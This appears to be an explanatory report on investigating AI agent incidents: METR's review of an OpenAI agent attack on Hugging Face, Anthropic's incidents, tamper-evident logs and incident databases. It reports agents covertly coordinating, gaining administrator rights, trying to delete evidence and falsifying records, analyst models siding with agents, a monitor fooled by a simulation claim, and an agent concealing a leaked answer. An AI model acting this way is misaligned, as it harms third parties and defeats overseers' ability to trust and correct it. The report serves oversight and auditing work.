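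2. For each message, an AI analyst searched every transcript for the action that wrote it, and tried other methods if the first search failed.
3. The investigators counted the messages whose author or exact action had turned up.
4. They took that share as an estimate of how much of the agents' activity on the board the transcripts contained.

On the second visit, the investigators had run an earlier version of this analysis on the 285 selected transcripts. Of the 100 messages in that sample, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of those to their authors. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more closely and traced six. It then drew a larger sample of 2,000 messages, kept roughly 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors the search had missed, OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

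The intervals below use the exact binomial method. They account for random variation in which messages were sampled, but not for mistakes by the analysts.

| Transcripts | Test | Traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285, selected | Attack messages, first search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4–48% |
| 285, selected | Attack messages, closer search | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16–68% |
| 285, selected | OpenAI's larger sample | About 75 of 300 | 25% | 20–30% |
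| 1,300 | All messages, to the exact action | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86–97% |
| 1,300 | All messages, to an agent | 99 of 100 | 99% | 95–100% |

Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate but enough to show that the selected set had a serious gap. Even the more favourable count of six is hard to reconcile with a set containing more than about two thirds of the attack messages. The final set did far better, and its interval does not overlap with any of the earlier intervals.

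The count rose from three to six only because the second search of the same transcripts was more thorough. When an analyst fails to trace a message, the transcript may be missing or the analyst may have overlooked it, so a low score can exaggerate the gap. A high score is more reassuring, as long as the analyst has not matched messages to the wrong agents.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their final set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. The 90% figure is a fair reading of 93 out of 100, though the true share could be as low as 86%. The sample alone doesn't quite support "well over 95%", since the interval for 99 out of 100 starts at about 95%.

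### Activity missing from both records

A larger sample would not fix the test's main weakness, which is that both the search and the sample would miss an agent that never used the board. OpenAI found the additional transcripts by searching for the board's address, and the investigators then tested the set with messages from the same board.

If 1,000 agents had used the board and another 200 had coordinated only through an outside file store, the investigators could have traced 99 of their 100 messages and still missed one agent in six.

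Agents also communicated outside the main board. They started another board on the same server about five hours before the main one, and exchanged files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the server. The investigators' scans suggest that the other channels together carried only a small minority of the relevant messages. But nearly all the transcripts they scanned came from agents that had used the main board, so the scans would probably have missed a group that never used it.

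The test could also miss agents that posted very little. If 100 missing agents had posted five messages each, they would account for 500 of the roughly 63,000 messages, and a random sample of 100 messages would include none of those 500 about 45% of the time.

The test also depends on the board's contents being intact. The investigators received only the entries that began with the agents' usual two letters, about 1.2 million of some 20 million in that part of the server. They and an OpenAI researcher checked a sample of the rest and saw nothing that looked like deliberate communication. Deletion is harder to rule out, because agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. The investigators saw some agents try to delete messages but none succeed. They think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important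 way, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check this.

The transcripts also had gaps, because an agent's container, the closed environment in which it worked, sometimes reset and wiped the latest part of its transcript. The investigators estimate that resets erased the records of 3–4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages fell into these gaps. Both came from the same agent, which later noted in its reasoning that it was seeing its own messages but did not remember sending them.

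An unknown share of the transcripts also break off early. One sampled message appeared on the board about three and a half hours after its author's transcript ended. Many agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, and the investigators could not find out why.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for places where an agent had seen the time, for instance in a website's response, and estimated the times in between. When they hid a known time and predicted it from its neighbours, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of about 139,000 predictions were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates matched them to within a few minutes.

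The worst prediction was off by about nine hours, however, and the test could not cover the beginnings and ends of transcripts, where errors are likely to be larger. An error of hours could make a cause appear to come after its effect, for example by placing an agent's break-in before the message that prompted it. A developer could easily prevent this by recording the time of every action as it happens.

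### Reading 1,300 transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 of them would contain nearly a billion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute around 35 working years to read. The investigators had six days on site, and they gave most of the reading to AI analysts. This used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which pay for the use of a developer's models. That is about $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free.

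The analysts ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Filters that block requests about hacking interfered at first, so OpenAI provided access without them.

The analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators spot-checked the analysts' work, but it was hard to follow without the surrounding context and ran to well over 1,000 pages. The investigators ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, but did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of them.

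The analysts also tended to side with the agents they read about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first analyst might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it.

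The investigators saw no sign that an analyst had lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed. An analyst model from another developer might be less inclined to sympathise, though OpenAI would probably hesitate to send raw transcripts to a competitor's model.

A different model might not solve the problem. Anthropic tested new monitors on the transcripts of its own incidents and found that they would have missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and accepted its claim that it was in a simulation.

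People might not do much better even if they had the time. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave human auditors full transcripts of research projects, some of which a researcher had deliberately sabotaged. The auditors did not reliably beat chance at identifying the sabotaged projects.

### The terms that OpenAI set

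OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misconduct. Three of METR's other questions were out of scope: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies.

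OpenAI said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. Those reasons make sense for an inquiry into that attack alone, but the dates exclude the first notes between agents in May and the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the investigators could describe how the agents collaborated that week but not how they had started collaborating.

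The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The public therefore has to trust these paraphrases, which the investigators mark as uncertain in a few places. Anthropic was more open about one of its own incidents and published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyse.

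Redactions can also remove more of the substance. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that METR warned, in a November report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, that some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk were missing. With such a warning, readers at least know that they are not seeing the full case.

The most serious restriction was probably that the investigators could not run the unreleased model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, although they could read its transcripts. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution after the attack, but it prevented the experiments that METR considers part of a proper investigation.

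Such experiments led Anthropic to doubt its first explanation of its own incidents. In July it reported, based on what its models wrote in their reasoning, that they appeared to attack real companies because they believed they were in a simulation. It has since re-run the models from various points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now considers the model's reasoning biased and regrets making such strong claims based on it.

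In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. It carried on in most of the re-runs, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. One agent in the Hugging Face attack likewise refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Without access to the model to re-run it, nobody can tell whether that agent would usually have refused or did so by chance.

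Critics doubt that the investigation was independent. OpenAI chose the period and questions to be studied, supplied all the data, and could cut text from the report. It can also decide whether to invite the same researchers back after the next incident. Some critics argue that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once it was clear that they could not study how the agents began collaborating. Others want a law requiring developers to admit investigators after serious incidents, so that access no longer depends on the developers' goodwill.

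Wijk and colleagues concede that some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction were affected by knowing that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They still stand by their findings. They took no payment apart from the API credits, and they describe OpenAI as very forthcoming in answering questions and sharing more data on request.

The visits suggest that withdrawing early would have been a mistake. If the investigators had left on 3 August, they would never have seen the fuller set. They obtained it after measuring the gap and describing it in a draft, which probably put some pressure on OpenAI. But the pressure worked because the company was willing to respond. It had already decided once not to collect the data, and it could have made the same decision again.

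### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents too, on broader terms. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the investigation will initially last eight weeks, and the two organisations can agree to extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

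In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's investigation, Anthropic's staff found a set of test runs with internet access that their July search of 141,006 runs had missed. These led them to a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January. Anthropic had therefore unknowingly based its July report on an incomplete set of transcripts.

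The discovery lag for this incident was at least 182 days, counting from January 31 to August 1. That is longer than any known lag for the other incidents of 2026. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 180 days, it would have lost the transcript of this incident before anyone knew to look for it.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

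This is a kind of completeness test that uses known incidents instead of sampled messages, but there are only four. A search that catches only 40% of such incidents would still find all four about once in 40 tries. The four may also be easier to find than any that remain, because Anthropic had already found each one by searching transcripts.

METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents yet. None of the posts it lists between 22 September and 20 October is about them. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report concerns the company's use of AI in research and is separate from the incident investigation. If the eight weeks began on 9 September, when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on 4 November.

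## Making logs tamper-evident, and what that cannot prove

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not fully rule out that agents had altered or deleted messages, because agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the message board. A tamper-evident log would have helped them, because it lets a reader detect that an entry has been changed or deleted, though it does not prevent this. Researchers proposed several such logs for AI agents in 2026. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes one and lists completeness as a non-goal, because the system guarantees the integrity of recorded events, "not that all events reach the recorder".

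### Hash chains

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can in practice find a second text that gives it too. In a hash chain, software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

**h(i) = H(h(i−1) || entry(i))**

H is the hash function, entry(i) is the entry at position i, and || joins two texts end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value for h(0).

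Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, but a toy function shows the mechanism. Suppose each entry is a monitor's score out of 100. The toy function adds the score to the previous hash, multiplies the total by 37 and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts at 100 and the first score is 12, which makes a total of 112. Multiplying by 37 gives 4,144, so the first hash is 144. Later, an engineer changes the third score from 31 to 13, and an auditor recomputes the chain from the start.

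| Entry | Score as written | Stored hash | Score after the change | Recomputed hash | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 144 | 12 | 144 | Passes |
| 2 | 8 | 624 | 8 | 624 | Passes |
| 3 | 31 | 235 | 13 | 569 | Fails |
| 4 | 22 | 509 | 22 | 867 | Fails |

The engineer could try to hide the change by replacing the stored hash of entry 3 with 569, but entry 4 would still fail its check. If the engineer also replaced 509 with 867, every check would pass. In a log of a million entries, a computer could rewrite all the later hashes within seconds. A chain therefore offers little protection against someone who can edit the whole log, and a developer can usually edit its own logs.

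### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

The developer can solve this problem by regularly sending the latest hash to someone it does not control, such as a regulator or a public timestamping service. If a regulator had received 509 before the engineer made the change, the rewritten chain's final hash, 867, would not match it. The latest hash depends on every earlier entry, so the regulator only has to store one short string, and it learns nothing about the entries' contents.

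*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that an outsider is necessary because readers still have to trust the operator if it runs the log within its own systems. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes software that authorises agents' actions, acknowledges the same limit. The software's chain exposes ordinary edits and deletions, but only a hash stored elsewhere would reveal that someone had rewritten the entire table.

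Detecting deletions at the end of a log also requires an outside copy. If the engineer removes entry 4, the chain ends at 235 and passes every check. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor who replays the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated it, but this is true only if the auditor knows where the chain should end. Their design does allow developers to anchor the log to an outside timestamping service, from which the auditor could learn the endpoint.

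A developer that lodges a hash of its log with outsiders every hour can still rewrite entries added since the last hash without detection. So can an agent that takes over the server. A dishonest developer might also keep two versions of the log and give each of two outsiders a different hash. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of public logging techniques, a log of this kind should be append-only and show everyone the same information. Outsiders can check whether they were shown the same log by comparing their hashes.

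### Checking one entry with a Merkle tree

To check an entry against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor has to recompute every hash that follows it, which normally means having all those entries. That is awkward if the log holds a million entries or private customer data. A Merkle tree avoids the problem. Software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash is left, which is called the root. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

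```
root  = H(h1234 || h5678)
h1234 = H(h12 || h34)      h5678 = H(h56 || h78)
h12   = H(h1 || h2)        h34   = H(h3 || h4)
h56   = H(h5 || h6)        h78   = H(h7 || h8)
```

Suppose an auditor holds the root and wants to check entry 3. The developer supplies the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678.

1. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get h3.
2. Joining h3 with h4 and hashing the result gives h34.
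3. Joining h12 with h34 and hashing gives h1234.
4. Joining h1234 with h5678 and hashing gives the root, which should match the one the auditor holds.

An auditor needs three extra hashes for a log of eight entries, because log2(8) = 3. In general, a log of n entries requires about log2(n) hashes, so a log of a million entries requires about 20. The auditor does not see the other entries.

A developer can also prove that it has only added to the log. As *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) explains, a short consistency proof can show that a larger tree grew from a smaller one without changes to the earlier entries. A regulator holding the root from the end of May could use this proof to check that the log at the end of June still contained everything from May.

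These techniques already work at large scale. *Right to History* (2026) reports that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify secure websites, uses Merkle trees and covers billions of certificates. The paper also cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

A selection of genuine entries can still be misleading. OpenAI could have supplied a valid proof for each of the 285 transcripts it first gave the outside investigators, and the set would still have missed most of the attack. A Merkle tree is more useful if the auditor chooses the entries. If the developer has lodged the root and the number of entries, the auditor can draw random positions and ask for the entry at each one, with its proof. The developer can refuse to provide an entry but can't substitute a more flattering one.

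Developers also have to delete old data, which can make a log impossible to verify. The system in *aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents of each entry and builds the chain from fingerprints of the encrypted contents. When the retention period ends, the software erases those contents and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still passes its checks, so an auditor can confirm that an event was recorded and see the system's decision, but can no longer read the details. If OpenAI had used this method with a 30-day retention period, investigators in July could have proved that an agent wrote a file to the package server on 20 April, but they could not have read the file.

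### Two designs for audit trails

In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues published a design that uses a hash chain to link records from a language model's whole life, covering training data, the choice of a base model, fine-tuning, evaluation, deployment and operation. Small pieces of software called emitters, placed inside the tools engineers already use, add an entry whenever something important happens. During training, for example, they record the start of a run, its test results and each saved copy of the model. After deployment, they record changes to settings, triggered safety filters, and the opening and closing of incidents.

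Staff record approvals and waivers in the same chain as the technical entries, under the same identifiers. An auditor who starts from an incident can therefore look up the deployment, find which model version was running, and see who approved it and whether anyone had waived a control. Software can check some rules, such as one requiring approval before any deployment.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank's AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage to a customer. The audit trail would show which model and prompts the assistant was using and who had authorised them. The bank would still have to read other logs and interview staff to find out why this customer received that advice.

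Ojewale and colleagues built part of the design as a small open-source Python library. It writes entries to a file, chains them with the hash function SHA-256, and includes a verifier that reports the first mismatch. The library shows that engineers can add such a trail to common training and deployment tools with little code. Ojewale and colleagues call the overhead modest but give no measurements, and they report no trial in which anyone attacked the log, wrote to it under heavy load or used it for a real audit.

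In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (June 2026) argued that companies should treat auditing as producing evidence. Ordinary log entries contain what a programmer decided to print, usually to help other programmers fix faults. In Tallam's design, a gate checks each action an agent proposes and writes a record in a fixed format. The record shows who delegated authority to the agent, what the gate decided and under which rules, and whether the enforcing systems carried out the decision. The gate signs the record and links it to related ones.

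Auditors should be able to use these records even when some are missing. Suppose an agent is allowed to read a database and draft emails but not send them. The third of its five records is missing, but the fourth refers to it. An auditor can tell that there was a third action and, if the gate worked, that it was not sending an email. If the fourth record did not refer to the third, the auditor could mistake the missing record for a period when the agent did nothing.

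Tallam tested this kind of reconstruction on a thousand synthetic workflows and reports that it never left out an action that had happened. By the paper's definition, the set of possible actions should narrow as the auditor obtains more records, but the paper reports that it never shrank in the tests, which is puzzling. The tests also cannot show how often real agents would get around the gate, because they used synthetic workflows in which every action leaves a record.

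The two designs cover different evidence. Ojewale and colleagues' trail connects an incident to decisions made months earlier, but it stores only short summaries and fingerprints of what the model received and produced. Tallam's records describe individual actions in much more detail. They are also harder to omit by accident, because the gate writes a record as it handles each action, whereas in the January design an engineer has to remember to attach an emitter. But the gate can record only what it detects. OpenAI's agents used a server meant for software packages to pass messages and reach the internet, and a gate that treated requests to that server as routine would have recorded them as permitted downloads and uploads.

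### Records lost under load

Software can also lose records by accident. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a gate that sits between an agent and a computer's operating system. For each action, the gate writes up to four entries to a shared file, covering the decision, the execution, a receipt and the closing of the task. The file contained all the expected entries when the tests ran one at a time, but entries disappeared without warning when several writers used it at once.

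Two programs that add to the same file at the same moment can overwrite each other's entries or leave damaged or incomplete ("torn") lines. Jing counted 12 torn lines. The first two columns below give the measured losses. The other two are calculated on the assumption that each action should leave four entries and that losses are independent.

| Simultaneous writers | Entries lost | Actions with all four entries | Actions with no entries |
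|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 67% | Under 0.01% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 22% | 1% |

Even with eight writers, most damaged sets would contain at least one entry, so an auditor who knew to expect four could see that some were missing. If the log held only one entry per action, nearly a third of the actions would leave no trace.

Jing fixed the problem by making each writer lock the file, write its entry in one operation and wait until the computer had saved it. No entries were then lost in five repetitions at each number of writers tested, up to eight, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the file also skipped damaged lines silently, so nobody would have known that the record was incomplete unless someone counted those lines separately.

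The percentages probably don't apply to frontier developers. They come from one small program on one Windows computer, in a preprint by a single author. Companies that run many agents usually send their logs to databases or queues built for simultaneous writers. Still, a log can appear complete when tested under light load but lose entries under normal load. Auditors could check for this with little effort by having many programs write numbered entries at once and counting how many arrive.

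If the software computes hashes only after entries reach the log file, a hash chain will not reveal entries lost on the way, because they were never part of it. If several processes write to the log and each computes its own hashes, two may link to the same previous entry, and the check will fail even though nobody has tampered with the log. Developers can avoid both problems by numbering events at their source and having one process build the chain.

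### Four ways a log can fail

In the invented data job, an engineer later changed a score, and no tool logged a query. An engineer might also delete line 4475, which shows the query. An entry can also be false from the start, like those that agents falsified in some of the Hugging Face transcripts.

The table shows which safeguards can reveal each failure. It assumes that an outsider holds a recent hash.

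| Failure | Hash chain | Sequence numbers | Separate write permissions | Second independent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry changed later | Yes, if the outsider's hash predates the change | No | No, but they make it harder | Yes, if it contains the same detail |
| Entry deleted | Yes, if the outsider's hash covers the entry | Yes, unless someone renumbers the rest or cuts off the end | No, but they make it harder | Yes |
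| Entry never written | No | Only if software numbered the event before losing it | No | Yes, if the event reached that record |
| Entry false when written | No | No | No, but they can stop an agent writing its own record | Sometimes, if the two records conflict |

Using hashes and sequence numbers together can help an investigator tell a lost entry from an edited one. The verifier in *aiAuthZ* includes the sequence number in each hash and reports missing numbers, changed entries and mismatched links separately.

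Restricting who can write to a log mostly prevents tampering. Jing's system, for example, keeps the gate and its log outside the area where the agent can write. Developers can also prevent the staff who run an evaluation from editing its log. The protection ends if an agent obtains administrator rights, as OpenAI's agents did on the package server.

Only a second record can reveal an event that the first log never received. *Hearsay* (2026) proposes one for the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and normally writes the account of each run. A process that the harness does not control logs every request to the model and every reply. Software then compares the two accounts to find what the harness omitted, which appears only in the second log, and what it invented or rewrote, which appears only in its own account. The paper recommends automating this comparison because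 giving readers the second log did not improve their answers to questions about the run.

If a model falsely writes that it ran a test, a second log will contain the same claim, and comparing the two logs will not reveal the error. *Hearsay* acknowledges that its log shows what was said, not whether it was true. To check the claim, an auditor needs a record from the system that would have run the test.

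Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented case of this kind. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one email in a chat window. The mail gateway's records show that the email was sent, but the server that issues formal approvals has no record of approving it. The firm's policy required a formal approval, so if the server's log is complete, this single email disproves the claim, even if the agent's log has a perfect hash chain.

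The firm would need much more evidence to prove its claim, because it would have to show that the gateway recorded every external email in the period and that each one had a valid approval. For another email in the example, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour while moving data. Zhao would have the auditor call that case undecidable and name the missing record. This rule is sensible, since developers could otherwise benefit from losing evidence. An agent that found another way to send documents would not appear in any of the three records, including the gateway's log.

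### Version histories for incident records

Staff often have good reasons to revise incident records, such as learning of more victims, so a log that flagged every change as tampering would be useless for these records. But if staff overwrite the old text, outsiders can't tell a correction from an attempt to make the event look less serious.

A version history preserves the current text and every earlier version. *Auditable data structures* (2023) describes a suitable format called a log-backed map. The map holds the latest version of each record, and a separate log lists every edit in order. Anyone with access can replay the edits and check that they produce the current text. Tallam applies a similar rule to audit records, where a correction is a new record that refers to the original and leaves it unchanged.

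The invented incident from the first section might have this history:

| Version | Date | Severity | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 May | 2 of 4 | First report, covering one run |
| 2 | 18 May | 3 of 4 | Staff found four similar runs |
| 3 | 25 May | 2 of 4 | Network records showed that no data had left the company |

Someone who saw only the final version would think the severity had always been 2. The history shows that staff considered the incident more serious for a week, so an auditor can ask whom they told during that week and whether the network records justified the reduction. Each version should also record its author and the evidence they used.

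The histories of many incidents can reveal patterns that no single record would. Suppose a developer publishes only incidents of severity 3 or above, and its staff reduce 12 of 40 such incidents to severity 2 in the week before publication. The reductions may all be correct, but an auditor should read those 12 first.

If the developer links the versions in a hash chain and gives the latest hash to an outsider, it can't later alter or remove an old version without detection. Numbering the incidents guards against the quiet removal of a whole record. If staff decide that incident 32 duplicates incident 31, they should keep number 32 in the log, mark it as withdrawn and give the reason.

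A version history can't reveal an event that staff dismissed before opening a record. Developers can narrow this gap by numbering each alert when a monitor raises it, before anyone decides whether to write a report. That would also capture more of the early drafting, which staff might otherwise do in private documents until the wording was safe. For events that never raised an alert, auditors still need the transcripts or a report from someone else, such as the victim.

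A version history also doesn't show that any version is true. Anthropic, for example, came to doubt its first explanation of its incidents. Readers need the transcripts the company based that explanation on to judge whether it was reasonable at the time.

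## Curated incident databases: METR's catalogue and the public collections

Most people who read about AI incidents will never see a transcript or a developer's internal incident record, so they depend on collections compiled by third parties. METR's catalogue contains 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are much larger and rely mainly on news reports.

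### How METR compiled its catalogue

METR compiled the catalogue for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how their staff used the models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the report concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The catalogue was part of METR's evidence on whether agents would try anything harmful.

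An incident qualified if an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR left out tests that someone had designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR gives these sources for the entries:

| Source | Entries |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes on new models) | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the assessment, anonymously | 2 |

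METR had an AI agent search public documents, and included in its catalogue every individual incident that a company had described in enough detail. METR believes most of these 24 incidents happened during real use.

The companies influenced 26 of the 44 entries, because they wrote the public accounts and decided which private incidents to share. None of the 24 public entries came from Google or Meta, which may be because their agents behaved better or because the two companies published less. A company could stay out of this part of the catalogue by describing its incidents vaguely or not at all. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or never caught.

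METR scores each incident on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, such as by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception covers what the agent did to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to the user. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people actively investigating it or trying to shut it down.

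Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. It rates overreach by how hard the same act would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover the act reliably. Seven of the entries come from Opus 4.7's own system card, so the model was partly grading itself. METR includes the rubric and prompts in an appendix to its report, so an auditor could repeat the grading with another developer's model.

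In 25 of the 44 incidents the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five its deception could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. The catalogue is weak evidence about other incidents, however, because METR could include only those that someone had noticed, and an incident in which the agent wiped its own transcript would have been much harder to notice.

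### One case from event to score

*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary on METR's report, describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer to a question it was supposed to work out. The agent then gave a wider confidence interval (the range in which the true value probably lies) so that its result would not look "implausibly tight".

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the true value was 412. An agent that had done the work honestly might have answered "between 300 and 550". This agent knew the answer and could have written "between 410 and 414", but that would have made the user suspicious, so it wrote "between 380 and 450".

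METR's published criteria allow a rough placement, though the official scores are in the report's appendix:

1. **Inclusion.** The agent acted deliberately, and no user would want an estimate that the agent had adjusted to hide its source. The case qualifies as long as nobody had designed the test to provoke such behaviour.
2. **Overreach.** The agent came across the answer by accident and did not break into anything. Its overreach was slight, probably in the lowest tier.
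3. **Deception.** METR's examples of deception include choosing an approach that reduces the risk of getting caught, which fits this case well. A user who saw only the final range would probably have believed it, so the score should be above the lowest tier. It should also be well below the top, because the agent did not resist an investigation.
4. **Position within the tier.** The grader has to judge how reliably someone could have discovered the deception. This would be hard from the answer alone and much easier from the agent's written reasoning.

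Analysts had also found activity in the model's features, or internal patterns, related to "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". This supports the view that the agent widened the range on purpose. Few outsiders could repeat the analysis, because it requires access to the model's internals.

The score does not depend on what the agent did in other runs, so a catalogue entry does not show whether the behaviour was a rare lapse or a habit. An agent that came across leaked answers in 50 runs and hid this from the user in only one would get the same entry for that run as an agent that hid it in all 50.

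### How news reports become database records

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and human editors decide what to do with them. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editors do not investigate whether the allegations are true.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article or court filing. An incident is the editors' record of one event, with a title, a description of about 500 characters and links to the reports. A second article about the same event, or a later lawsuit over it, is another report on the same incident.

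The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists the attack on Hugging Face as one incident, number 1604, with 12 reports, and Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July as three incidents with 16 reports each. Many of the same articles probably appear under all three, so adding up the reports would count them three times. OpenAI's Medicare case has its own record with six reports. The record identifies the portal as belonging to Australia's Medicare scheme, not the American programme.

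Before creating an incident, editors ask five questions:

- Did a specific event happen?
- Can they identify an AI system?
- Did the system help cause the event?
- Was there harm or a credible near harm?
- Is the evidence good enough?

For the third question, editors usually ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A near harm counts only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. Editors would therefore normally leave out an agent's attempted misconduct if a built-in safeguard stopped it, although an auditor would want to know about the attempt.

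Editors also search existing records so that they don't enter the same event twice. If a new event involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm, they can record it as a variant of the earlier one. Software flags companies and products with similar names as possible duplicates, but an editor has to decide whether they are the same. Merging two entries can change a company's incident count even though no new incident has occurred.

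The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates nearly all of this work. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process it has used since November 2024:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event, and passes on the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model filters out events that look irrelevant. A larger one classifies the rest as incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) or unrelated.
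3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes the title, summary, severity and other fields from three of the articles.
5. Software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

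The monitor collects articles on an event for four days. The OECD warns that the monitor is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. Important news of the Hugging Face attack came out on 16, 21 and 27 July and 26 August, so the monitor could easily have counted the attack more than once.

| | METR's catalogue | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources | Company documents and METR's tests | Public reports, mostly news | News |
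| What qualifies | An agent knowingly acted against the user's intention | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual or plausible harm |
| Who classifies | METR, with an AI grader | Human editors | Language models |
| Size | 44 incidents | Numbering had reached at least 1817 by late 2026 | About 17,104 incidents and hazards in August 2026 |

The OECD monitor is so large partly because its models use a broad definition of harm. According to the OECD's entries, the models labelled a contract for AI mine detection a hazard because the system might malfunction or someone might misuse it, and they labelled an AI-generated photograph's competition win an incident because the photograph had misled the public. The AI Incident Database's editors would probably have rejected the mine-detection contract, since nothing had gone wrong.

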